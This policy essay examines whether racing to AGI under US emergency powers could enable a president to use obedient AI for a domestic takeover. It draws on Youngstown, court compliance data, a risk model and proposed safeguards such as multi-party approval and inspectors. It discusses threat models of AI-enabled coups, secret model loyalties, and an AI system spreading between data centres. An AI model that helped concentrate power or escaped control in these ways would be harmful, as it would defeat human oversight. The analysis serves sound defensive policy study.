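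Nobody knows how far section 606 reaches, because its wording dates from the age of radio and telegraph and no president has used it to shut down the internet. IEEPA has a clearer record. In 2020 Trump tried to use it to ban the Chinese video app TikTok, relying on an emergency he had declared the year before. Federal judges blocked the ban, partly because IEEPA exempts most "informational materials". A company that publishes an open-weight model might claim the same exemption.

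These powers would give a president a lot of bargaining power over a company that needs foreign chips, government electricity contracts and a network connection. A chief executive who might lose all three would probably accept the president's terms for a joint project without waiting for a formal order. None of the powers amounts to nationalisation, however, or would let a president dismiss Congress.

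Opponents of the race have also begun to talk of an emergency. On 2 December 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders told the Senate that AI "is a national emergency and demands immediate and bold action from Congress". The speech had no legal effect, because only the president can declare a national emergency (Gioino, 2026, *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency*). Sanders wants a law that would pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. He accepted that the experts' fears might be misplaced but said he "would rather be safe than sorry" (Giella, 2026, *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban*).

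Sanders's bill has not moved since September, but he plans to bring it back, and Democrats will control both houses from January. Asking Congress for a law is much safer for the political order than asking a president for an emergency declaration. But a future president who shared Sanders's fears could stop AI companies with the same emergency powers that Trump could use to speed them up. A pause imposed this way might also last indefinitely, and the government would need to monitor data centres to enforce it.

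### The courts and the emergency tariffs

In February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled, by six votes to three, that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act did not authorise Trump's tariffs. Trump ended them the same day. On 24 March he renewed the trade emergency he had used to impose his worldwide tariffs, so it remained in force after its main purpose had gone.

The justices decided what the law allowed a president to do in an emergency without deciding whether America's trade deficits were one. Courts often treat that as a political question and leave it to the president, as Diamond explains. They are more willing to stop a president who does something the emergency law doesn't mention, which is also why they struck down Biden's plan to cancel student debt.

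Some judges have gone further. A judge Trump had appointed blocked him from taking control of the National Guard in Oregon, finding his reasons "simply untethered to facts". Five courts stopped his administration from halting offshore wind projects, despite its national security claims. In *The National Security Scam*, Farber (2026) sees courts becoming more sceptical of such claims because the administration makes so many of them.

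This would help an AI company if a president stretched an emergency law beyond its wording, but much less if the law gave him broad discretion. The Defense Production Act waiver requires only that a national emergency exist, and it removes the standards a judge would normally apply. Diamond writes that this leaves "arguably no law left for a court to apply". He wants judges to examine the government's real reasons more closely, but in an AGI project the government could keep the evidence classified.

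### A race without a finish line

The public can tell when a flood or a postal strike is over, but a race to AGI has no such clear end. Experts already disagree about whether AGI has arrived. Even if the United States clearly built it first, a president could say that the real prize was superintelligence, and later that the country had to protect its lead. If China won, the emergency would seem even more urgent.

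Truman's Korean War emergency is the closest precedent for an emergency declared over an AI race. The fighting stopped in 1953, but the emergency's powers lasted until 1978. The Senate Special Committee on the Termination of the National Emergency attributed this mostly to the Cold War, which had made the threat of conflict a normal part of life. An AI race would also be a long rivalry with a country that stays dangerous, so each new president would have the same reason to renew the emergency.

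Forethought expects cheap AI labour to revive little-used legal powers, and it could also revive old emergency laws. A Congress that passed such a law in 1950 could not have taken this into account.

### The case for emergency powers

The philosopher John Locke argued in the seventeenth century that a legislature is often too large and slow to deal with sudden danger, and that no law can foresee every accident. Even William Howard Taft, who thought a president had only the powers that the Constitution or Congress gave him, wanted to leave room for prompt action in emergencies.

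The bank closure of 1933 shows what speed can achieve. Depositors were withdrawing their money so fast that sound banks could fail along with bad ones. Roosevelt closed them all on 6 March, two days after taking office. Congress passed a banking law on 9 March, and when the banks began to reopen the following week, people brought their money back.

An AI emergency could move faster than a bank run. If thieves were copying a dangerous model, or an AI system were spreading between data centres, officials might need to disconnect computers within hours. A government without the legal power to do this could fail to prevent a disaster, and frightened voters might then elect someone who promised to ignore the constitution.

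A president who lacked emergency powers might also act illegally and in secret, as Bush did with surveillance after 2001. A declaration under the 1976 Act is at least public and names the laws it invokes, so opponents can argue about it and sue. This is a strong reason to reform the Act instead of abolishing it.

But the need to act quickly justifies emergency powers only for days or weeks. Congress took three days to act on the banks in 1933, and three days to authorise military force after the attacks of September 2001. That speed left too little time for scrutiny in 1933, when the House passed the banking bill after 38 minutes of debate without having seen the text. A month would give Congress enough time to read a bill before approving it.

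Members of both parties have proposed ending an emergency after 30 days unless Congress votes to continue it. The president's supporters would then need a majority in each house to extend an emergency, which would largely repair the damage from *Chadha*. The law professors Joshua Braver and Ilya Somin want both new legislation and much less deferential courts, according to the abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Braver & Somin on Emergency Powers* (2026). Diamond expects Trump to veto any bill that reduces his powers, so reform will probably have to wait for another president.

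Even a 30-day limit would protect less well in a race than after a hurricane, because few members of Congress would want to end an emergency if their opponents could accuse them of surrendering to China. Congress could make approval less automatic by requiring the president to report which powers he had used, which companies he had used them against, and what would have to happen before he gave up those powers.

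## The 1952 steel seizure: can existing checks contain an AGI project?

In April 1952, Truman cited the Korean War emergency when he took over most of the American steel industry. The Supreme Court ruled against him eight weeks later, and he gave the mills back. This is the best precedent for the belief that existing checks on a president could contain an AGI project.

### Eight weeks in 1952

The steelworkers' union and the steel companies had been arguing over a new contract since late 1951. Federal mediators and a wage board failed to settle the dispute, and the union called a strike for 12:01 a.m. on 9 April. American soldiers were fighting in Korea, and Truman believed a stoppage would endanger their supply of weapons. A few hours before the deadline, he ordered the commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take possession of the mills and keep them running.

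Very little changed inside the mills. Sawyer told the company presidents to stay on as managers for the United States, and Truman's order let the companies keep paying dividends. Truman reported the seizure to Congress the next morning and again twelve days later, but Congress took no action.

Truman had other legal options. Teaching American History's *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* notes that he could have used the Taft–Hartley Act, which he had vetoed, to send the strikers back to work for 80 days. The Defense Production Act also had a procedure for taking property. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), his lawyers called that procedure "much too cumbersome, involved, and time-consuming" for the crisis and argued that the president had "inherent power" to act.

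A district judge rejected that argument on 30 April, and an appeals court suspended his ruling the same day. The Supreme Court took the case on 3 May and ruled against the seizure, six to three, on 2 June. Justice Hugo Black wrote for the Court that no law authorised the seizure and that Congress had in 1947 rejected seizure as a way to settle strikes. He wrote that keeping labour disputes from stopping production was "a job for the Nation's lawmakers, not for its military authorities".

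Truman returned the mills that day, and the workers walked out for 53 days. He asked Congress for the power to seize the mills lawfully, and Congress refused. The strike ended in July on much the same terms the union had proposed four months earlier.

### Jackson's three categories

Each of the six justices in the majority in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Company v. Sawyer* wrote his own opinion. Robert Jackson wrote the one that presidents and judges still cite. He had been Franklin Roosevelt's attorney general when Roosevelt seized an aircraft factory in 1941, so he knew the arguments for presidential power firsthand. He argued that a president's powers vary depending on what Congress has done.

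A president who acts with Congress's approval is at his strongest, because he has his own powers plus everything Congress can delegate. If Congress created a joint AGI project and allowed the president to take over a laboratory for it, the owners could sue for compensation but would have little chance of getting the laboratory back. The courts would mostly enforce the limits Congress had written into the law, so they could do little if it had written none.

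When Congress has neither granted nor denied a power, a president who uses it acts in what Jackson called a "zone of twilight", where the result depends more on events than on legal theory. Jackson warned that a passive Congress may invite a president to act alone. A president would most likely gain control of an AI laboratory in this way, because no single step of the soft nationalisation that Convergence Analysis expects would look like a seizure. The steel companies went to court because they objected, but a laboratory that had agreed to each step in return for electricity and contracts would have no reason to sue, so a judge might never consider whether the arrangement was lawful.

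A president who acts against the will of Congress can rely only on the powers that Congress cannot limit. Justice Jackson put Truman in this position because Congress had provided several procedures for taking private property and Truman had used none of them. One of those procedures lets the government take over a plant that refuses compulsory military orders. It is still law, though it is unclear whether a statute written for factories covers an AI model. A president who ignored it and sent soldiers into a data centre would be in much the same position as Truman, and in a weaker one if Congress had forbidden the takeover by law.

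His lawyers would then probably rely on his role as commander in chief. Jackson was willing to give presidents great freedom to use force against the outside world, but none when they turned it "inward" to settle a labour dispute. An AI system is harder to classify than a steel mill, because the same model could plan a missile defence and read Americans' messages. The government would call the takeover national defence, and judges might accept this, as two did this year when they upheld the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic.

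Jackson also wrote that no doctrine the Court could announce would seem to him "more sinister and alarming" than one allowing a president to gain control over the country's internal affairs by sending troops abroad. The same objection applies to a president who claims new powers at home because the country is racing China.

### Why optimists trust the old institutions

In *IV. The Project*, part of Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner calls his case for government control a Burkean argument, after Edmund Burke, an eighteenth-century politician who trusted long-tested institutions over newly designed ones. American institutions have lasted more than two hundred years, while the special arrangements for governing AI laboratories, he writes, "collapsed the first time they were tested". He is presumably referring to November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive and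 had to take him back within days. Aschenbrenner adds that the US military could already seize power, and that nobody tries to prevent this by giving private companies nuclear weapons.

The record gives him a good deal of support. Richard Nixon handed over his secret White House recordings in 1974 after the Supreme Court ordered him to, although they ended his presidency. Trump dropped his emergency tariffs the day the same court ruled against him. A president who wanted to escape every check would also have to deal with Congress's control of money, fifty state governments, regular elections, officers who might refuse illegal orders, and a free press.

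Goldstein and Salib compare today's pessimists to Karl Marx, who correctly saw that industry was concentrating wealth and power but wrongly predicted that only revolution could stop it. Democracies built welfare states and broke up the largest companies instead, but they were slow to act. The American government didn't break up Standard Oil until 1911, when the company was 41 years old. Goldstein and Salib also accept that liberal institutions may need radical changes to survive AI, since a system that gave votes to AIs could fail if anyone could copy a voter.

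Bullock and colleagues give optimists a reason not to weaken the state too much. They draw on the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson's idea of a narrow corridor, in which a free society can fail because its state is either too strong or too weak. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) cites the steel case in describing how courts, regulators and markets keep a country inside the corridor. With AGI, a government could provide better services and audit itself more thoroughly.

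But Bullock and colleagues warn that free institutions do not necessarily sustain themselves, and that their survival depends partly on technology. They cite research suggesting that factory work helped democracy because industrial workers could organise in large numbers and were hard to suppress. If that is right, two centuries of success are weaker evidence than they seem, because governments needed workers, clerks and soldiers throughout that time.

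Aschenbrenner's own essay contains the best evidence against his claim that existing checks make the state safer than a company. He lists generals who refuse illegal orders among those checks. But he says in a footnote that the head of a private laboratory could stage a coup without the employees' cooperation, because AI would by then have replaced most of them. He also expects the whole American arsenal to be obsolete by the early 2030s. If AI can remove a laboratory's employees as a check on its chief executive, it can also remove many of the officers who check a president.

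Even so, his comparison with a private laboratory is fairly sound. A president starts with more checks than a laboratory's chief executive does, even if automation weakens them. It is harder to judge whether enough of them would remain.

### Testing each check

Each check needs information, time and people who will act on it.

| Check | Does it need the project's secrets? | How fast can it act? | Whose cooperation does it need? |
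|---|---|---|---|
| **Courts** | Yes, because someone must know enough to sue | Weeks to years | Officials who carry out the ruling |
| **Control of budgets** | Partly, because secret programmes can hide their purpose | Months | Agencies that respect spending limits |
| **Federalism** | For most lawsuits, but not for running elections | Days to months | State officials, whom the president can't dismiss |
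| **Elections** | Yes, if voters are to judge the project | Up to two years | State and local election staff |
| **Officer corps** | No, because officers receive the orders | Minutes to hours | The officers themselves |
| **Free press** | Yes, usually from a leak | Hours after a leak | Voters, judges and legislators who respond |

The steel companies could sue at once because everyone knew Truman had seized the mills. In 2013 the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to foreign-intelligence surveillance because the lawyers, journalists and activists who brought it couldn't prove that the government was intercepting their messages. People who suspected a secret AGI project was watching them would face the same obstacle.

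The Court decided the steel case 55 days after the seizure, which is very fast for a major constitutional ruling. If AI were speeding up research tenfold, a laboratory could make a year and a half of progress in that time. A judge could pause the project with a temporary order, but only if someone had already sued.

Congress's control of budgets constrains a project most when the project is expensive and publicly funded. Jackson pointed out that although Congress cannot take command of the army from the president, only Congress can provide an army to command. An AGI project that needed $100 billion of federal money every year would also need continued support from a majority of Congress. But private investors already pay for most advanced AI, and a joint project that used their data centres could need very little money from Congress. Public funding would therefore give Congress more power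 over the project, even though it looks like a step towards state control.

State governments are a useful check mainly because their officials don't work for the president. They run elections, command their own police and can sue in federal court. They have much less power over an AGI project, because federal law overrides state law and a state generally can't regulate what happens inside a federal laboratory. A president can also take command of a state's National Guard in some circumstances.

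Elections were still working in 2026, and the Democrats who take over both houses of Congress in January will be able to hold hearings and demand documents. Opposition control matters because a president's own party may not restrain him. Jackson doubted that it would, writing that party loyalties are "sometimes more binding than law". But the next chance to change the majority is two years away, and voters can't punish a decision they don't know about. So elections, though a good defence against a slow accumulation of power, would do almost nothing to stop a takeover that lasts a week.

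Officers are the only people in the table who would both know about an illegal order immediately and be able to stop it within hours. In Seoul, soldiers' reluctance gave lawmakers time to vote. Automation would weaken this check more directly than any other. That is a serious problem for relying on the six checks together, because courts, legislators and reporters could all remain in place and still act too late.

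### Would a president obey?

No one could have forced Truman to return the steel mills. Federal marshals enforce judges' orders, but they work for the Justice Department, which answers to the president. The president can also pardon officials convicted of criminal contempt. Truman obeyed because he accepted that the Supreme Court had the last word.

Defying the ruling would also have been difficult. The companies' own managers were running the mills for Sawyer, and after the ruling they no longer had to follow his orders. More than half a million union members wanted to strike. Truman would have needed many people to keep making steel, whereas a president who refused to return a highly automated laboratory might need only a few technicians.

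Recent evidence on compliance with court orders is mixed. *Trump flouts lower court rulings in unprecedented display of executive power* (Thanawala, 2026) describes an Associated Press review of the first 15 months of Trump's second term. District judges found that the administration was violating an order in at least 31 lawsuits, about one in eight of those in which courts had at least temporarily blocked its actions. Former judges and legal scholars could recall at most a few violations during the full terms of other recent presidents.

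The administration eventually backed down in about a third of the 31 cases. In nearly half, a higher court allowed the policy, limited the judge's response to the violation, or did both. The White House said it obeys lawful rulings, and Will Chamberlain, a conservative lawyer, told the AP that officials were "generally complying, appealing and winning". That is a fair defence of some of the policies, but it does little to justify disobedience, because people must normally obey a court order until a higher court lifts it.

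The Independent's *What order?* reports an earlier Washington Post analysis, which found that plaintiffs or judges had accused the administration of resisting 57 of 165 orders, about a third. Accusations are easier to make than judicial findings, which probably explains much of the difference from the AP's figure.

The AP's count of 31 lawsuits also excludes more than 250 violations in individual immigration cases. In Minnesota, Judge Patrick Schiltz listed at least 96 orders that officials had violated in 74 cases since 1 January 2026, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *ICE and Immigration Judges Refuse to Comply with Habeas Orders*. Many of these orders concerned the release or treatment of one person. Some violations may have resulted from disorganisation, but disorganisation can still keep a person detained past the release date.

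The violations that courts missed are more relevant to an AGI project. Lawfare examined cases from New Jersey and found that some violations did not appear in the court records. The judges would probably not have known about them if the government had not admitted them elsewhere. A prisoner's lawyer can at least find out whether the client is still in jail, but if a judge ordered a secret project to stop using a model against Americans, people outside the project might be unable to tell whether it had complied.

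An American president in 2026 would therefore probably obey a high-profile Supreme Court ruling, as Trump did over tariffs. The evidence gives much less reason to expect a president to obey a little-known order from a district judge, and disputes over an AGI project would often begin with such orders.

### What Congress could add

*America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), which supports a national project, accepts that traditional checks and balances were not designed for superintelligence and that the project would need its own system of oversight. Bullock and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about AGI in government. They expect a very small number of people to make the decisions if AGI is controllable and nobody deliberately divides control of it. They recommend combining AI with human officials who can still exercise judgment and answer for the result.

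Congress could begin by limiting how the project may be used at home. An 1878 law already generally bars the army from enforcing civilian law, and a similar law for military AI could forbid its use against legislators, courts, elections and lawful political activity. This limit would help even if Congress also approved the project. Under Jackson's categories, a president who broke it would be acting against a law rather than relying on Congress's silence, and a judge would have a clear rule to enforce.

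A second addition would require several people to approve the most important decisions, such as training a much stronger model or changing whose orders it follows. The system itself should be built so that it can't carry out these decisions without the approvals, because a rule on paper would depend on the same officials it was meant to restrain.

*Chadha*, the ruling that ended Congress's veto over emergencies, makes it doubtful that members of Congress could hold one of the keys. A president might dismiss any key-holder inside the executive branch and appoint a friend. A judge would be safer, since the president can't dismiss judges, and they already approve search warrants. Aschenbrenner suggests that the Senate should confirm the project's most important officials, which would at least let senators question them before they took charge.

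Requiring several approvals would slow the government down, perhaps during an attack. Congress could let officials disconnect a dangerous system immediately but require every approval before they used it against people in the United States. Stopping a system usually threatens the political order much less than giving it new tasks.

Legislators would also need staff who could enter the project, read its records and explain them. Senator Rockefeller could not consult his staff about the NSA's secret programme after 2001, and an AGI project would be far more technical. In 1995 Congress closed its Office of Technology Assessment, which had advised it on science. A permanent team with security clearances would cost little compared with the project and could start work before a crisis.

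Finally, Congress and the courts could have AI as capable as the executive's, on computers that the executive does not control. A judge could use it to test the government's technical claims. The government might object that each extra copy is another target for thieves. Keeping the copies in secure rooms that belong to Congress and the courts, instead of giving one to every member, could address much of that objection.

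Congress had not enacted this set of protections by early December 2026, and the best-known AI bills took other approaches. Senator Sanders's bill would ban superintelligence instead of dividing control over it. A bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025 would have the Energy Department test advanced AI and study possible government responses to superintelligence, including nationalisation. The tests could give Congress better information, but nationalisation without limits on domestic use would put the president in Jackson's strongest category.

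Reformers of Section 702 want agencies to get a judge's warrant before searching for an American's messages, which is the closest thing to requiring a second party's approval. That rule would cover one kind of surveillance, whichever AI the agencies used, but it would not govern the project that built the AI. Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and supporters will have to reintroduce it.

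## Should governments count these dangers as costs of winning?

Even if Congress added all of those protections, the government would still have to decide whether to race. It would probably treat that as a national security decision, so the answer depends partly on what national security is supposed to protect.

### What national security protects

Suppose a president uses AGI to shut down Congress. This self-coup counts as a defeat only if national security includes the constitutional order. If security means defending territory, the country has lost nothing, because nobody has invaded. If it means keeping the current government safe, the country is more secure than before, because nobody can remove the president.

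American officials promise to protect their country's political order. Military officers and civil servants swear to defend the Constitution "against all enemies, foreign and domestic", a phrase Congress introduced during the Civil War. The president also swears to defend the Constitution. Enlisted soldiers, unlike officers, also promise to obey the president's orders.

*NSC 68*, the main American strategy paper of the early Cold War, gives a similar answer. The secret 1950 National Security Council paper argued for a large military build-up against the Soviet Union, and said the country's fundamental purpose was to assure "the integrity and vitality of our free society". On that view, the army and the territory matter because a free society needs them.

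Wolfers (1952), in *"National Security" as an Ambiguous Symbol*, defined security more loosely, as "the absence of threats to acquired values". Wolfers, a political scientist at Yale, was mostly writing about attacks from abroad, and his definition doesn't settle which values a country should protect. But he argued that each gain in security requires giving up something else a country values, and that at some point the gain is no longer worth the sacrifice. He also thought that no country could be completely secure unless it could dominate the world, in which case its insecurities would be "internalized" and probably magnified. This is close to Katzke and Futerman's argument, though Wolfers gave the idea only one sentence and did not explain how this would happen.

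### A simple model

Let *P* be the chance that a country builds AGI before its rival. Let *q* be the chance that its political order then fails from within, and *f* the chance that the order fails if the rival wins. The total chance of losing the political order is:

*P* × *q* + (1 − *P*) × *f*

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a country has a 60% chance of losing its political order if its rival wins. If the country races, it has a 70% chance of coming first. If it works more slowly and openly, it has a 50% chance of coming first, and a 5% chance of losing its political order after winning. Its total risk of losing its political order under the slower approach is 0.5 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.6, or 32.5%.

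Racing carries an 18% risk from defeat (0.3 × 0.6) plus a risk of 0.7 × *q* from failure at home, so it becomes the more dangerous policy once *q* is above about 21%. A government that ignored domestic failure under both policies would compare 18% with 30% and conclude that racing was clearly better.

The result depends heavily on how much racing improves the odds of winning. If racing raises them only from 50% to 55%, it is worse than not racing once *q* is above 10%. If it raises them to 90%, it is worse only once *q* is above 29%. A government should therefore want to know how close its rival is before it accepts any extra danger at home.

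The values of *f* and *q* are also connected. A system that could overpower the United States from abroad could probably help its commander overpower Congress, so people who think defeat would be disastrous also have reason to expect a high *q*. A low *f* gives less reason to expect a low *q*. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suggest that a country might need to be many generations of AI ahead to dominate a rival, and that the rival could prevent this by stealing models. Defeat would then be less dangerous, but AI could still replace the officials who might refuse a president's orders. If *f* is only 20%, racing is the worse choice when *q* is above about 9%.

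The model leaves out war and loss of control, which critics of racing usually put first. It also treats every loss of the political order as equally bad, although a foreign conquest and a self-coup could have very different consequences.

### If nobody builds AGI

Restraint in this example still ends with somebody building AGI. Suppose instead that the United States and China agree not to build it, and that the agreement has a 70% chance of holding. If it breaks down, the United States joins a race late, with a 30% chance of winning and a 30% chance of domestic failure if it wins. The risk after a breakdown is 51%, but the total risk is only 15.3%, because the chance of a breakdown is 30%.

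The table compares this agreement with the other two policies, assuming that *q* is 30% for a country that races.

| Policy | Total risk if the government ignores domestic failure | Total risk if it counts domestic failure |
|---|---|---|
| **Race** | 18% | 39% |
| **Restraint without an agreement** | 30% | 32.5% |
| **Agreement not to build AGI** | 12.6% | 15.3% |

With these numbers, the agreement is the best option whether or not a government counts domestic failure, but counting it greatly lowers how reliable the agreement has to be. A government that ignores domestic failure would prefer racing unless the agreement had at least a 57% chance of holding. If it counts domestic failure, a 24% chance is enough.

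Katzke and Futerman think countries could verify such an agreement. They expect a superintelligence project to be separate from the rest of the economy and easy to tell apart from civilian AI, and they say arms inspections have worked best under these conditions. Their argument is more convincing for superintelligence than for AGI. Companies already sell general-purpose models and keep improving them, so inspectors would have trouble deciding which improvement broke the agreement.

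Rendall and colleagues argue that, in the longer term, better algorithms will probably let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware, so an agreement might only delay AGI. An agreement with a 5% chance of collapsing each year would have about a 70% chance of lasting seven years. That could be enough time for Congress to set up independent inspectors and limit the domestic use of military AI, which would reduce *q* if somebody later built AGI. But if Congress did nothing, most of the danger would remain.

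Enforcing the agreement could also harm the political order, since the government would need new powers to inspect data centres. Adding a 5% risk of such harm while the agreement holds would raise the policy's total risk from 15.3% to 18.8%, still well below that of the other two policies.

### Does racing add anything?

One objection is that the danger comes from AGI and would exist without a race. A company that built AGI slowly could still give it a secret loyalty, and a president could still misuse it.

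This objection matters because, in the model, if racing leaves *q* unchanged, racing is the worse policy only when *q* is higher than *f*. Winning would have to threaten the political order more than losing does, and few Americans who fear a Chinese victory would believe that. The case against racing therefore depends mostly on whether a race makes failure at home more likely.

There are good reasons to think racing raises *q*, since haste and secrecy worsen most of the conditions that Forethought associates with AI-enabled coups. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that faster AI can't speed up every kind of protection. Better models might help engineers detect a secret loyalty, but legislators still need time to debate a law and voters need time to understand it. Nobody has measured how much racing affects *q*, though. If racing raised it only from 5% to 10%, the total risk from racing would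 be 25%, and racing would still be safer than restraint.

A government could also race with stronger safeguards. Suppose independent inspectors and divided control reduce *q* from 30% to 10% but slow the project, so that the chance of winning falls from 70% to 65%. The total risk then falls from 39% to 27.5%. The safeguards would lower the total risk as long as the chance of winning stayed above 42%. Counting the domestic danger gives a government a strong reason to protect its institutions even if it decides to race.

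### What the estimates can tell a government

All these probabilities are guesses, and a small change in them can reverse the result. But a government that leaves out *q* is also guessing, because it treats the chance of domestic failure as zero.

Davidson estimates a 10% chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States. This is a useful starting point for *q* but not a direct estimate of it, because it doesn't assume that the United States has won a race. If the country had a 70% chance of winning and a coup could happen only after a win, *q* would be about 14%. In the example, racing would then carry a total risk of 28%, compared with 32.5% for restraint. So a person could accept Davidson's estimate, take the danger seriously and still favour racing.

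His rough figure could easily be too high. It may also be too low for this purpose, since it isn't based on a rushed, secret project and may leave out slower damage to elections and courts.

Surveys of AI researchers are less helpful. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of 2,778 experts by Grace and colleagues, in which 40% saw at least an even chance of power-seeking AI emerging by 2043. That question was about AI pursuing power for itself, so the answers provide little evidence about people using obedient AI. More than half of the researchers also said authoritarian control of populations through AI deserved substantial or extreme concern, but they weren't estimating how likely it was, and most existing authoritarian governments didn't need AGI to come to power.

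Forecasters could make more progress by answering narrower questions. For example, they could ask how likely one official is to be able to change a national project's orders without a second person's approval, or how likely Congress is to have its own inspectors at the project before it trains its strongest model. The answers would show whether *q* was rising, though not its exact value.

### Would defeat by a rival be worse?

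Many supporters of racing would reject the assumption that a self-coup is as bad as defeat by China. A foreign power with a decisive advantage might never leave, while Americans could hope to remove a dictator of their own. South Koreans and Spaniards both restored democracy after long periods of military-backed rule.

Wolfers gives this objection some support. He thought there were excellent arguments for making almost any sacrifice to defend American independence, as long as no other community could offer the same liberty, justice and peace. But he insisted that people make those arguments instead of assuming that independence always comes first.

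In the model's first example, if defeat by a rival is twice as bad as a domestic takeover, racing is the worse choice only if *q* exceeds about 38%. If defeat is three times as bad, the threshold is 55%. Someone who thinks defeat is that much worse can therefore accept a lot of domestic danger and still want to race.

It is much less clear that a domestic takeover would be easier to reverse. South Korea's generals needed workers, students and soldiers to cooperate, and in 1987 mass protests forced them to accept free presidential elections. A ruler with AGI might not need that cooperation. If AI surveillance could make a foreign dictatorship permanent, it could probably do the same for an American one.

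A Chinese victory also might not end self-government in the United States. After the Second World War, Finland avoided policies that would anger Moscow, but it kept its parliament and free elections. China might similarly demand control over American foreign policy without trying to run the country. That would still be a serious loss of independence, and an all-powerful China could demand more later. But supporters of racing can't assume that *f* is close to 100%.

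People outside the United States might weigh these dangers differently, because an American usurper with a decisive military advantage could threaten Canada or Japan as well as Congress. These allies have reason to care about *q* even if their own constitutions are secure, and they could ask for safeguards in exchange for the chips or electricity they supply.

### Would the argument restrain China?

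China's army belongs to the Communist Party, and political officers work alongside its commanders to keep it loyal. The Party has good reason to worry about small armed groups. In October 1976, less than a month after Mao Zedong's death, his successor used the leadership's guard unit to arrest Mao's widow and three of her allies.

President Xi Jinping has spent the past two years removing the army's top commanders. In October 2025 the Party expelled nine senior officers, including He Weidong, a vice-chairman of the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces. In January 2026 the authorities announced investigations of the other vice-chairman, Zhang Youxia, and the chief of the joint staff, Liu Zhenli (CNA's *China removes ex-top general Zhang from Central Military Commission*, 2026). Their removal in August left the commission with two active members, including Xi, down from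 seven (AsiaOne's *China removes 2 top generals from supreme military command body*, 2026).

The Party then expelled Zhang Youxia and Liu Zhenli in September for "serious discipline and law violations", according to China Military's *Zhang Youxia, Liu Zhenli expelled from CPC, military* (2026). Mann (2026), in *China's Military Purge Explained for US Readers*, counts another 33 Party expulsions on 29 October. Wright (2026), in *China’s Military Purges Accelerate*, describes a New York Times report that Zhang Shengmin, the general who led the purges, has joined the Politburo.

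The official charges don't show that Xi feared a coup, and corruption in the army may be enough to explain the removals. But The Straits Times' *China’s purges of top military commanders spur questions about war-waging ability* (2026) reports that they strengthened Xi's control but raised doubts about the army's readiness for war. If so, Xi has accepted some military weakness in return for more control at home. An American president who slowed an AGI project to protect the constitution would make a similar trade, although Xi is protecting the Party's rule and his own position.

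Xi would have reason to fear whoever ran a superintelligence, but distrust of his generals could also make him more eager to race if he wants machines to replace them. Other Party leaders have more to lose, because a ruler with an obedient AI would no longer need their support. They may have little chance to object, since so few members are left on the military commission.

The domestic argument is therefore unlikely to restrain China as strongly as it might restrain a democracy. The danger to the United States remains, because the chance of a domestic takeover after an American victory doesn't depend on whether Xi faces a similar risk. But an agreement is harder to reach, because in Katzke and Futerman's trust dilemma, Beijing needs its own reasons to prefer mutual restraint. Most of those reasons would probably have to come from fear of war or of losing control of the AI.

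### Critics who leave it out

Many people oppose racing without counting the danger to the winner's own political order. The three dangers Rendall and colleagues list are defeat, war and loss of control. They mention the danger to the winner's political order only when replying to Aschenbrenner, who fears that superintelligence could make totalitarian rule permanent. They say an American monopoly could also empower "*internal* dictators", then return to the danger of war with China.

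They evidently consider the danger real. Two of the three authors, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, had listed the misuse of obedient AGI as a catastrophic risk a year earlier. But their main concern there was a group or individual taking over the world, and they defined a catastrophe as at least 100 million deaths or something of similar moral importance. Using AGI to end free elections in one country might not meet that definition.

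The case against racing is simpler without the domestic danger. An official who would be offended by talk of an American dictatorship may still worry about nuclear war. And if war and loss of control are sufficient reasons not to race, the case doesn't need a third.

The omission matters more when these critics propose remedies. Rendall and colleagues want the United States and China to cooperate on AI safety research, so that whoever first deploys superintelligence knows how to make it pursue the right goals. This would reduce the risk of losing control. But research that makes AI follow its operator's wishes more reliably could also help a usurper. A government that considered only the three dangers might believe it had dealt with the risks of winning when *q* had stayed the same or risen.

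### Who would do the counting?

A government may agree that the constitution matters and still refuse to consider itself a threat to it. *NSC 68* claimed that no measure against the Kremlin, "covert or overt, violent or non-violent", would endanger the integrity of the American system. It added that the measures must suit their purpose and not be excessive, but it left the government to judge whether they met those conditions. The NSA's predecessors were already collecting Americans' telegrams under Project SHAMROCK.

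Officials have sometimes counted a different domestic cost. In June 1953, the National Security Council named two main threats to the country's "fundamental values and institutions": Soviet power and the damage that years of military spending might do to the American economy (Lay 1953, *Report to the National Security Council by the Executive Secretary (Lay)*).

That October the Council argued about whether to count the second threat alongside the first. The meeting record (National Security Council, 1953) shows that the military chiefs wanted to meet the Soviet threat even if that changed the American way of life. Treasury Secretary George Humphrey and the budget director, Joseph Dodge, objected. President Eisenhower said that America could beat the whole world "if we were willing to adopt the system of Adolph Hitler". He thought people would accept sacrifices for a year or two, but that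 the government would need compulsory controls to sustain the effort indefinitely.

They agreed as a compromise that the government would meet the Soviet threat while trying to avoid serious harm to the economy or "undermining our fundamental values and institutions". The National Security Council's *Summary Statement of Existing Basic National Security Policy* later repeated those words. The officials were thinking of taxes, inflation and economic controls, and nobody in the discussion raised the possibility of a coup. But they accepted that a policy could defeat the enemy and still damage what it was meant to protect.

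Humphrey and Dodge were powerful defenders of the economy at the meeting because they ran departments responsible for the budget. No department had a similar interest in protecting political freedom from the government. Despite the promise to protect American values, Eisenhower suspended Oppenheimer's access to secrets two months after the meeting, and the FBI began COINTELPRO in 1956.

So Congress should not rely on the president's staff to estimate *q*. The Congressional Budget Office, whose staff don't work for the president, already estimates the cost of nearly every bill that a committee approves. A small office with security clearances could do something similar for an AGI project. Before each round of funding, it could report to both parties how many people can command the system, who can stop them and which safeguards the project has removed. If the project needed no federal money,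 Congress could require the report before the government took a larger role in the project.

Even officials who trust themselves with AGI may find a report on these dangers useful, because they don't know who will succeed them and can usually imagine a political opponent misusing the technology.

Treating threats to the constitution as a matter of national security is also dangerous. An agency told to look for domestic enemies may start watching journalists, protesters and the project's own critics, as the FBI did during the Cold War. Wolfers warned that people could label almost any policy "national security", an attractive and possibly deceptive name. The office should therefore examine who has power over the AI, not everyone else's political opinions.
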